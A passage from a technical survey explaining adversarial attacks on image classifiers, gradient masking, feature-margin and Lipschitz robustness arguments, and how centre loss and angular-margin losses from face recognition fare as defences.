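# Centre Loss and Class Prototypes as a Defence Against Adversarial Examples

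## Adversarial examples, feature space and what separation can guarantee

Most of a neural network that classifies images is a feature map, which turns the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A short final step then turns that vector into a class. Centre loss is a training penalty that pulls the feature vectors of each class towards one point, the class centre, so that the classes form tight groups in feature space. Since 2018, researchers have proposed centre loss and related methods built on class prototypes (vectors that stand for a class) as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. They reason that if the groups are tight and far apart, an attacker has to move the feature vector a long way to change the class, and a tiny change to the image should not be able to do that. Whether it can depends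 on how much the feature map can amplify a tiny change, which centre loss does not limit.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is an image $x+\delta$ that the classifier puts in a class other than $y$, where the size of $\delta$ stays within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget. A value of $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only with a specified norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of $\delta$. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$.

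The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. To a person, the result mostly looks like the same photograph with some grain. Under an ℓ2 budget, commonly 0.5, the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

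Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which no successful $\delta$ exists within the budget. Nobody can search every allowed change, so researchers run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper bound for the images tested, because a stronger, undiscovered attack might succeed on more of them. The undefended network they examined classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

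### How the standard attacks search

A white-box attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. The classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. A loss function, usually the cross-entropy, turns these scores into a number that grows as they favour the correct class less. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel value.

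The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every input value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. It tests whether a single straight step is enough to fool the classifier. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) treats FGSM as a minimum test, because a model that fails it is not robust in any useful sense, and even one that passes may still fail against almost any stronger attack.

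Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. With step size $\alpha$, and with $P$ standing for the operation that pulls any value back inside the budget when it has strayed out,

$$x^{(t+1)} = P\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)},y))\big).$$

PGD usually starts at a random point within the perturbation budget. It then searches locally for the highest loss within that budget, using gradient ascent. The number in a label such as PGD-20 is the number of steps.

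The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It minimises the size of $\delta$ together with a term built on the gap between scores, $-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i$, where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. The gap is positive when a wrong class outscores the right one, so it tracks the classifier's decision more directly than cross-entropy does. The original attack gives a distance for each image, but many later papers use only its loss and run it at a fixed budget, so "accuracy under C&W" often means accuracy under PGD with a different objective. The original attack became known for its 100% success rate against defensive distillation, whose inventors had claimed that it cut attack success to 0.5%.

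The choice of attack changes the measured accuracy considerably, even for a network with some real robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a defended WideResNet-28-10, a common design for CIFAR-10, keeps 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, a tougher standard test, at the same budget of 8/255.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 defences were failing so often after publication that a paper's own robustness figure said little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put part of the blame on PGD as people ran it. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck on a plateau, the cross-entropy can give useless gradients, and most authors tried nothing except PGD and its weaker relatives. Their answer, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks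 that needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 iterations. It begins with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on a "difference of logits ratio", which divides one gap between scores by another. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
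- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks at the network's output and keeps what helps, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Square Attack adds diversity to the ensemble and is most useful when a network's gradients are uninformative. The other attacks all follow gradients, so such a network can defeat them all even if adversarial examples lie close by. Square Attack avoids this problem because it uses random search. But it can also miss adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks find, so using it alone can greatly overstate robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a test of a face-recognition network trained with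 a method meant to protect the privacy of its training data. At a budget of 0.031, the network kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack, 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under either version of Auto-PGD and 0% under the four combined.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. Among the 49 defences without randomness, Khan and colleagues report eight drops of more than 30 points.

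Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible one. An adaptive attack, designed for the defence under test, may be stronger. *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags an accuracy figure as possibly too high.

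### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when adversarial examples exist but its gradients do not help to find them. A gradient-based attack then fails for a reason unrelated to the distance between the image and the decision boundary.

The simplest way for this to happen is arithmetic. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to class $i$. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

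If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0. Each term of the gradient is then close to zero, and at some point the computer rounds the whole gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so neither do the decisions, but the attacker no longer has a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original scores, the gradient was zero in nearly every coordinate and PGD achieved little. When they divided the scores by a constant, PGD worked far better, although the classifier's decisions were the same.

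In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence's design can obfuscate gradients. Some defences contain steps that have no proper derivative. Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is an unreliable guide to the next. A third group chains so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

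Their paper also lists warning signs, and these are what a reader can check in a published table:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. PGD can do everything FGSM can and more, so if FGSM fools more images, PGD has got stuck.
- A black-box attack, which sees less, does better than a white-box attack. This includes gradient-free search, and also adversarial examples that the attacker made on another network and carried over.
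- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not bring more success, or an unlimited budget leaves some images standing. With no limit the attacker could swap the picture for another one, so any accuracy above zero is a fault of the attack.

Croce and Hein's experiment suggests that large differences in robust accuracy between attack losses are a further warning sign. Across 43 models, attacks using the C&W loss gave robust accuracies up to 21 points higher than attacks using the logit ratio, and never more than five points lower. If the results differ greatly for one model, at least one loss gives an overestimate of its robustness. A large change in robust accuracy when the same defence is used with another architecture is a weaker sign. It suggests that the effect comes from something other than the proposed principle,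 but architectures also differ in robustness for legitimate reasons, and Athalye and colleagues do not include it in their list. They also warn that their signs may not cover every case, so finding none of them is encouraging but not proof of robustness.

### Adversarial training and the current yardstick

One of the nine ICLR defences came through with most of its claims intact. Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training itself. Where ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on clean images, adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst loss within the budget small:

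$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Each training step runs PGD on the current batch to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Athalye and colleagues tested a network trained this way and found that it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), with no sign of masked gradients.

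The inner attack in adversarial training has to be strong. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* also includes a network trained on single-step FGSM examples, which take less computation to generate. At 4/255 it keeps 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255 the network learns to make FGSM fail, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.00%, even though its clean accuracy is still 84.89%.

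A strong inner attack takes a lot of compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten PGD steps per image, which makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Its best model, trained on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

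The best entry on RobustBench is a modified copy of that model. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserted a filter before each activation function in the trained network. In each feature channel, the filter replaces values close to the channel's training-set average with that average. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 93.68% to 93.63%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of RobustBench models with undefended ones, still listed the modified model first in July 2026.

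The 75.28% figure needs some care because the filter masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues concede. Its output is flat near the average, so its gradient there is zero. They report that the gain also appears under black-box attacks, and that their own adaptive attack lowers the figure only slightly, leaving it well above the unmodified network's. These results are reassuring, though they come from the people who built the defence. The underlying network's 73.71% does not depend on the filter, and either figure works equally well for judging other defences.

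Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counts at this budget, the average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The top model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended classifier, so this kind of robustness also comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images. Robust accuracy seems to have a ceiling as well. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from their training runs that it levels off near 90%. In their small human study, people also scored around 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered, because about one in ten no longer showed what its label said. A reported robust accuracy of 80% at 8/255 without any adversarial training would therefore beat a record that took 300 million images to set, and a reported 95% would exceed the human score in that study.

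### Prototypes and the feature margin

The feature map $\varphi$ sends an image $x$ to its feature vector $\varphi(x)$. The most familiar kind of prototype is the class centre, usually the running mean of a class's features. Other methods learn prototypes during training or fix them beforehand. The nearest-prototype rule assigns an image to the class whose prototype is closest to $\varphi(x)$. Some networks use prototypes only during training and classify with an ordinary final layer. For those networks, the argument below applies to the features but does not strictly cover the predictions.

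Let $d^+$ be the distance from $\varphi(x)$ to the prototype of the correct class, and $d^-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Suppose an attack moves the feature vector by a distance $r$, in whatever direction it likes. The triangle inequality, which holds that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, limits the damage. The distance to the correct prototype can grow to at most $d^+ + r$, and the distance to any wrong one can shrink to no less than $d^- - r$. The prediction therefore stays correct as long as

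$$d^+ + r < d^- - r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r < m=\frac{d^- - d^+}{2}.$$

The quantity $m$ is the feature margin. With $d^-=9$ and $d^+=1$ it is 4, so an attacker who moves the features by less than 4 cannot change the answer. Khan and colleagues trace the idea to Crammer and colleagues, who used it in 2002 under the name "hypothesis margin" to study how well prototype classifiers generalise. Saralajew and colleagues showed in 2020 that it also limits adversarial perturbations.

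The margin is slightly cautious. The true boundary between two classes is the flat surface halfway between their prototypes, and if the prototypes lie a distance $D$ apart, the features are exactly

$$\frac{(d^-)^2-(d^+)^2}{2D}$$

away from it. In the example this is $40/D$. Geometry confines $D$ to the range from 8 to 10, so the true distance is between 4 and 5. It equals 4 when the feature vector sits on the straight line between the two prototypes, and so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more than the two distances.

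This is also where compactness and separation enter. If all the features of a class lie within $\rho$ of its prototype, and the prototypes are at least $D$ apart, then $d^+\le\rho$ and $d^-\ge D-\rho$, which gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{D}{2}-\rho .$$

Tighter clusters reduce $\rho$ and better separation increases $D$, and either change raises the margin. With $D=10$ and $\rho=1$, the margin is again at least 4. The case for centre loss and related methods is sound up to this point.

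### From feature space back to the image

The attacker, however, changes the image and only moves the features by way of the feature map. To carry the guarantee over, one needs a limit on how much the map can stretch distances. That limit is the Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that

$$\|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|_2\le L\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

for all the images $x'$ in question. If the change to the image is smaller than $m/L$, the features move by less than $m$ and the prediction survives. So the safe radius around an image is the feature margin divided by $L$. Khan and colleagues state this as a theorem, with a proof of two lines, and cheerfully call it "somewhat trivial". It holds against every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet.

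To see what it demands, take the margin of 4 and the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The budget limits each value separately while the theorem uses Euclidean length, so the first job is a conversion. A perturbation that shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 has length

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.0314\times 55.4\approx 1.74 .$$

The guarantee covers the whole budget only if $4/L>1.74$, so $L$ must be below about 2.3. With $L=10$ the safe radius is 0.4, which covers an ℓ∞ budget of a little under 2/255. Covering the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 needs only $L$ below 8.

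### Why separation alone proves nothing

Suppose we multiply every feature and every prototype by ten. The distances 9 and 1 become 90 and 10, and the margin $m$ rises from 4 to 40. But the feature map also stretches everything ten times as much, so $L$ is ten times larger and $m/L$ is unchanged. Every image keeps the same nearest prototype. A table showing class centres moving further apart is therefore not evidence of robustness unless something is known about $L$.

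Dividing the separation by the width of the clusters removes the dependence on scale, but a larger ratio still does not guarantee greater robustness. A network with one feature, $\varphi(x)=\tanh(k\,g(x))$, and prototypes at −1 and +1 shows why. Here $g$ is a fixed function of the image, $k$ is a positive number that the designer chooses, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. As $k$ increases, the features move closer to the two prototypes, and the network improves without limit by any measure of compactness and separation. But the nearest prototype is +1 exactly when $g(x)$ is positive, whatever the value of $k$, so increasing $k$ changes no prediction on any image, clean or attacked, and the network has the same adversarial examples at $k=1$ and at $k=20$.

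The toy network also shows that a large $L$ does not prove weakness. Take a single-number input $x=1$, with $g(x)=x$. The boundary is at zero, so an attacker has to move the input by 1. At $k=1$ the margin is 0.76 and $L$ is 1, so the guarantee covers changes up to 0.76. At $k=20$ the margin is practically 1, but $L$ over the whole line is 20 and the guarantee shrinks to 0.05, although the attacker still has to move the input by 1. This drop is partly because $L$ is set by the steepest stretch anywhere on the line. Measuring the stretch only between $x=1$ and other points gives an $L$ of about 1.8, and the guarantee recovers to about 0.56. A large $L$ removes the proof of robustness, but only a successful attack can show that the classifier is fragile.

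That attack may be harder to find than it should be, because the same scaling masks gradients. At $k=20$ and $x=1$, a computer rounds tanh(20) to exactly 1 and returns a gradient of zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Real prototype classifiers can have a similar problem if they score each class by the negative squared distance to its prototype. With distances of 9 and 1, the scores differ by 80. Multiplying the features by ten raises the difference to 8,000, which makes the probability of the wrong class too small for the machine to store, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. Widening the gaps between classes can therefore raise the accuracy measured under PGD without moving the decision boundary.

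Pictures of neat clusters are also hard to trust because they show only natural images, which are a tiny fraction of the inputs an attacker can submit. Salvatore and colleagues took an undefended CIFAR-10 network and sampled inputs that it assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence. These inputs varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along about 10 by the same measure. A region that extends along so many dimensions will pass very close to almost any photograph, including photographs of other classes. Across 18 networks, those whose confident regions had fewer dimensions also had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation backed by a simplified geometric model, and the work did not examine prototype classifiers in particular. Still, if a network trained with centre loss has such regions, inputs whose features land on the "ship"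 prototype may lie very close to a photograph of a cat, and a plot of clean features would not show this.

Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, which in effect rules it out for networks of realistic size, so researchers use estimates or looser bounds. Reducing $L$ is not enough on its own. A network that gives the same output for every image has $L=0$ and is useless, and Khan and colleagues note that a tighter limit on $L$ also draws the features together, which shrinks the margin. The ratio of the margin to $L$ has to grow, and some prototype methods train for a small $L$ with this in mind. Centre loss acts only on distances in feature space, so robustness claims for a defence built on it alone have to be tested with attacks.

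## Centre loss in face recognition

Most image classifiers are used on the same classes they were trained on, but a face-recognition system is mostly used on people who were not in its training data. *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced centre loss to deal with this. The network was trained on photographs of 17,189 people, and its final layer could only classify a face as one of them. That layer is useless for anyone else, so face systems drop it after training and keep the feature map. For verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes both feature vectors and checks whether they are similar enough. For identification, which means putting a name to a face, it looks for the most similar photograph in a gallery.

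Ordinary training with cross-entropy does not prepare features well for this. It only requires the right class to score higher than the others, which classes can achieve by lying on different sides of a boundary. Suppose a network has a single feature, with two photographs of Anna at 1 and 9, one of Ben at 11, and the boundary at 10. The classifier gets all three right. But Anna's photograph at 9 is 8 away from her other one and only 2 away from Ben's, so a system that compares distances matches it with Ben's. Features therefore have to be compact as well as separable, and Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study on Center Loss for Deep Face Recognition*, give a sufficient condition for getting every pair right, which is that the largest distance within any person is smaller than the smallest distance between two people.

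### The loss and the moving centres

Centre loss adds a term for compactness to the cross-entropy. For a mini-batch, the small set of photographs that the network processes in one training step, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\big\|\varphi(x_i)-c_{y_i}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $c_{y_i}$ is the centre for the person in photograph $x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The gradient of the squared distance (with the factor of one half) with respect to a feature vector is simply $\varphi(x_i)-c_{y_i}$, so a photograph far from its centre feels a stronger pull than one close by.

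Ideally each centre would be the mean of all of that person's features. But the features change whenever the weights do, and recomputing the means over the whole training set after every step would take far too long. Wen and colleagues instead nudge each centre using only the photographs in the current batch. If the batch contains $n_j$ photographs of person $j$, the update is

$$\Delta c_j=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\big(c_j-\varphi(x_i)\big)}{1+n_j},\qquad c_j\leftarrow c_j-\alpha\,\Delta c_j ,$$

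with a rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If nobody in the batch is person $j$, the sum is empty and the centre stays put.

Suppose a person's centre is at (2, 1), two photographs of them have features (4, 1) and (3, 4), and $\alpha=0.5$. The differences $c_j-\varphi(x_i)$ are (−2, 0) and (−1, −3), and their sum is (−3, −3). Dividing by 1 + 2 gives (−1, −1), and subtracting $\alpha$ times this from the centre moves it to (2.5, 1.5). The mean of the two features is (3.5, 2.5), so the centre has moved a third of the way to it. Half the sum of squared distances has fallen from 7 to 4.5, although neither feature has moved. The weight update then pulls the features towards the centre.

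The 1 in the denominator makes the centre move less when the batch contains few photographs of that person. With $\alpha=0.5$, it moves a quarter of the way for one photograph and nearly half for many. Wen and colleagues introduced $\alpha$ so that a few mislabelled photographs could not move a centre far. Their 2019 version replaces the 1 with a tiny constant that only prevents division by zero, so a centre moves the same fraction of the way however many photographs the batch contains.

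The centre term is not enough on its own, because it is exactly zero when the network sends every photograph to the same point and all the centres are there too. Wen and colleagues note that training with this term alone would shrink the features and centres to zero. Cross-entropy prevents this. If all photographs have the same features, they all get the same scores, and with 17,189 equally common people the average cross-entropy cannot fall below $\ln 17{,}189\approx 9.75$. To lower it further, the network has to separate the features of different people.

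Like the feature margin, though, the centre term depends on the scale of the features. Dividing all the features by ten divides the centre term by a hundred once the centres have adjusted to the new scale, and larger weights in the final layer can keep every score the same. A low centre loss is therefore weak evidence that classes are compact relative to the gaps between them.

### What the loss achieved

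Wen and colleagues first illustrated the effect on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They reduced the last hidden layer to two units so that they could plot each image's features directly. With cross-entropy alone, the features of the ten digits occupied separate regions but spread widely within them. Adding the centre term pulled each digit's features closer to their centre, by an amount that depended on $\lambda$. All the plotted images were unaltered, and the plots for cross-entropy alone included both training and test digits.

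The face experiments compared three networks of identical design, trained with cross-entropy alone, cross-entropy plus contrastive loss, and cross-entropy plus centre loss. Contrastive loss works on pairs of photographs, pulling together those of the same person and pushing apart those of different people. The training set contained 0.7 million photographs from public web collections and excluded anyone who appeared in the test sets. The parameters $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ were fixed at 0.003 and 0.5.

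The networks were then tested on three benchmarks. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), they had to judge whether 6,000 pairs of web photographs showed the same person, and on YouTube Faces they did the same for 5,000 pairs of videos. MegaFace is harder and has two tasks. In identification, the system has to find the right person in a gallery that also contains a million photographs of other people. In verification, it has to recognise pairs of the same person at a threshold that accepts only one in a million pairs of different people. For MegaFace's small-training-set category, the three networks were trained on 0.49 million photographs.

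| Training loss | LFW | YouTube Faces | MegaFace identification | MegaFace verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.37% | 91.1% | 41.9% | 41.3% |
| Cross-entropy + contrastive loss | 99.10% | 93.8% | 57.2% | 70.0% |
| Cross-entropy + centre loss | 99.28% | 94.9% | 65.2% | 76.5% |

On LFW, the centre term cut the number of wrong pairs from about 158 to about 43 out of 6,000. It beat contrastive loss by only 11 pairs there, but by six to eight percentage points on MegaFace. Training took 14 hours, compared with 22 for contrastive loss, because the centre term doesn't need pairs of images. Google's FaceNet did better, with 99.63% on LFW and 70.5% on MegaFace identification, but it was trained on hundreds of millions of private photographs.

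The MegaFace figures are probably all too low. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) checked the benchmark by hand for *ArcFace* and found many wrong labels. Correcting them raised the identification rate of one of their own networks from 77.50% to 91.75%. Label errors should affect three networks of the same design in much the same way, so the gain from centre loss looks real even if the absolute numbers are wrong.

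In 2019, Wen and colleagues allowed the centre to be a ball instead of a point, with no penalty for features inside it. They used a stricter test on LFW, in which the system must identify known people while raising false alarms on at most 1% of strangers. Cross-entropy alone scored 63.88%. A point centre with $\lambda=0.01$ scored only slightly higher, at 64.74%, though it raised the verification rate from 89.61% to 96.25%. With a ball of radius 25, the identification rate rose to 79.32%, while the average distance from a feature to its centre rose from 12.05 to 25.39. The most outlying photographs went from 3.31 to 2.32 times the average distance from their centre. Pulling a class towards a single point is therefore not always the best way to recognise its members. A person's photographs differ in pose, age and lighting, and a looser target seems to leave the network freer to deal with the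 hard ones.

### From vector quantisation to angular margins

Researchers represented classes by points long before deep networks. Learning vector quantisation, which Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s, finds the prototype nearest to each training example and moves it towards the example if their classes match, or away if they don't. It usually works on the input or on fixed features, though later versions also learn the features, and some of these have robustness certificates.

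The main alternative when centre loss appeared was the triplet loss, which uses no centres at all. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained on triplets made of a photograph $x^a$, another of the same person $x^p$ and one of somebody else $x^n$. Their loss is zero once

$$\|\varphi(x^a)-\varphi(x^p)\|_2^2+0.2\le\|\varphi(x^a)-\varphi(x^n)\|_2^2 .$$

The triplet loss only compares distances, so a person's photographs can spread out as long as photographs of strangers stay further away. For this reason, Schroff and colleagues preferred it to losses that push all of a person's photographs onto one point. Choosing the triplets is difficult. There are far too many to use them all, and the network learns nothing from most of them because they already satisfy the margin. Choosing the hardest ones can make the network collapse, with every feature at zero, so Schroff and colleagues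 picked photographs of strangers that were further away than the matching photograph, but by less than the margin.

Prototypical networks, which Jake Snell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applied class means to learning from few examples. For each new class, the network averages the features of a handful of labelled images to make a prototype. It then assigns other images to the class with the nearest prototype.

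Face recognition moved from distances to angles. In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) argued that a penalty on straight-line distance fits badly with cross-entropy, which spreads features out by direction. They also pointed out that centre loss explicitly encourages only compactness and leaves separation to cross-entropy. In an ordinary final layer, the score for class $j$ is the dot product of the feature vector and a weight vector $W_j$. If all the weight vectors have length 1 and there are no added constants, the class with the highest score is the one whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the feature vector. The final layer then follows a nearest-prototype rule, with the weight vectors as class prototypes and angle in place of distance.

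To make the classes compact, these methods handicap the correct class during training. Let $\theta$ be the angle between a photograph's features and the weight vector of the right person. Without a handicap, the score is $\cos\theta$ times a scale factor. Deng and colleagues write the three best-known variants as one formula, which replaces $\cos\theta$ with

$$\cos(a_1\theta+a_2)-a_3 .$$

SphereFace multiplies the angle by $a_1$, *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a constant $a_3$ from the cosine, and ArcFace adds a constant $a_2$ to the angle. At an angle of 30°, the plain cosine is 0.87. With the settings that Deng and colleagues found best, it becomes 0.76 for SphereFace ($a_1=1.35$), 0.52 for CosFace ($a_3=0.35$) and 0.52 for ArcFace ($a_2=0.5$ radians, or about 29°). To recover the lost score, the network has to bring the features closer to the right weight vector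 or move them further from the wrong ones.

Deng and colleagues measured how closely the weight vectors match the classes they are meant to represent. With ArcFace, a weight vector lies on average 14.29° from the mean direction of its class's training features. With the same normalised setup but no handicap, the gap is 44.26°, so the weights represent the classes poorly. They also tested a penalty similar to centre loss, on the angle between each photograph and its class's weight vector. It cut the average angle between a training photograph and its class mean from 50.5° to 17.5°, but it also reduced the average angle between a class mean and its nearest neighbour from 59.2° to 24.1°. ArcFace left the classes wider, at 38.5°, but kept nearest neighbours 65.8° apart, and it was more accurate than the penalty on all three face sets tested.

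The angular losses soon outperformed centre loss. The 2019 comparison used the same network design and the same 2.9 million training photographs for each loss. On the strict LFW identification test, SphereFace scored 91.34% and the best version of centre loss scored 83.61%. That version made each centre a multiple of the corresponding weight vector, because Wen and colleagues had noticed that the two pointed in similar directions even without this constraint.

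### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Wen and colleagues wrote of "robust face recognition", and their benchmarks test some kinds of robustness. LFW varies pose, expression and lighting, and YouTube Faces adds video. None of these tests, in 2016 or 2019, includes photographs altered to fool the network. The idea of using the loss against attackers came later, and Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018) pursued it in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*.

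Even the strictest benchmark provides little evidence of how well a network resists an attacker. A false accept rate of one in a million means that the network almost never matches ordinary photographs of two different people. But that rate is an average over photographs that weren't chosen to fool the network, while an attacker searches for the rare exception.

That search needs only small changes to the attacks on classifiers. To impersonate someone whose photograph is $t$, the attacker looks for

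$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(t)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

and PGD can run on this distance just as it runs on the cross-entropy. To avoid recognition, the attacker maximises the distance to their own stored photograph instead. Neither attack involves the final layer or the training classes, so both work on people the network has never seen.

The stored photograph now serves as the prototype, and the Lipschitz argument carries over with $d-\tau$ in place of the feature margin, where $d$ is the distance between the two feature vectors and $\tau$ is the distance below which the system accepts a match. FaceNet gives all its feature vectors length 1, and Schroff and colleagues illustrate it with a threshold of 1.1 on the squared distance, so $\tau\approx1.05$. Two strangers whose features are at right angles are about 1.41 apart, so an attack must move one feature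 vector by at least 0.36 to produce a match. At FaceNet's smallest image size, 96×96 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every colour value has a Euclidean length of about 5.2. To guarantee that no change up to this size produces a match, $L$ would have to be below about 0.07. The triplet loss and the angular margins limit $L$ no more than centre loss does, so they give no such guarantee either.

An attacker without access to the target network can prepare the attack on a surrogate, a similar network of their own, and hope that it also works on the target. Some surrogates are also trained with these losses. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) uses a CosFace network as a surrogate to attack systems that alter faces to hide people's identities.

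Recent evidence on resistance comes mainly from face networks that were also adversarially trained. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested such ArcFace and CosFace networks on LFW. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network, succeeded against them less than 4% of the time. The paper's own attack, which relies on a local surrogate, worked against one of the adversarially trained networks but not the others.

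Those results don't show how much the angular margins contributed, because all the ArcFace and CosFace networks in the test also had adversarial training, which is known to help on its own. ZOO uses only the network's outputs, and a white-box attack could do better. The paper explains the surrogate attack's results by saying that adversarially trained networks produce similarity scores very unlike those of the attacker's local model. An attacker with the network's weights would not need a local model and so would not face that obstacle.

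## Centre loss added to an ordinary classifier: the first robustness tests

In November 2018, Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld added centre loss, previously used in face recognition, to ordinary image classifiers to test whether it would protect them from attack. They kept Wen and colleagues' sum of cross-entropy and centre loss, but raised the weight λ on the centre loss from 0.003 to 1. The centre term depends on the scale of the features, so the two weights are not strictly comparable, but at a similar scale the pull towards the centres would be more than 300 times stronger. The networks still classified with an ordinary final layer, so the centres shaped the features during training but were not used for prediction.

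### The idea of pockets

Training images occupy only some parts of feature space. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "pockets" for the low-probability regions between classes, where natural images rarely fall. The final layer still assigns a class to every point in a pocket, and an attacker can exploit this by moving an image into one. The researchers hypothesised that compact, well-separated classes leave fewer pockets to exploit.

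This is hard to accept literally, because shrinking the clusters makes the empty space bigger. If the features have 100 dimensions, halving a cluster's radius divides its volume by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and the final layer still assigns a class to every point in the freed space. A more charitable reading is that what matters is whether a small change to the image can carry the features across the empty space, not how much of it there is. This is the feature-margin argument again, and it still needs a limit on how far the feature map stretches distances.

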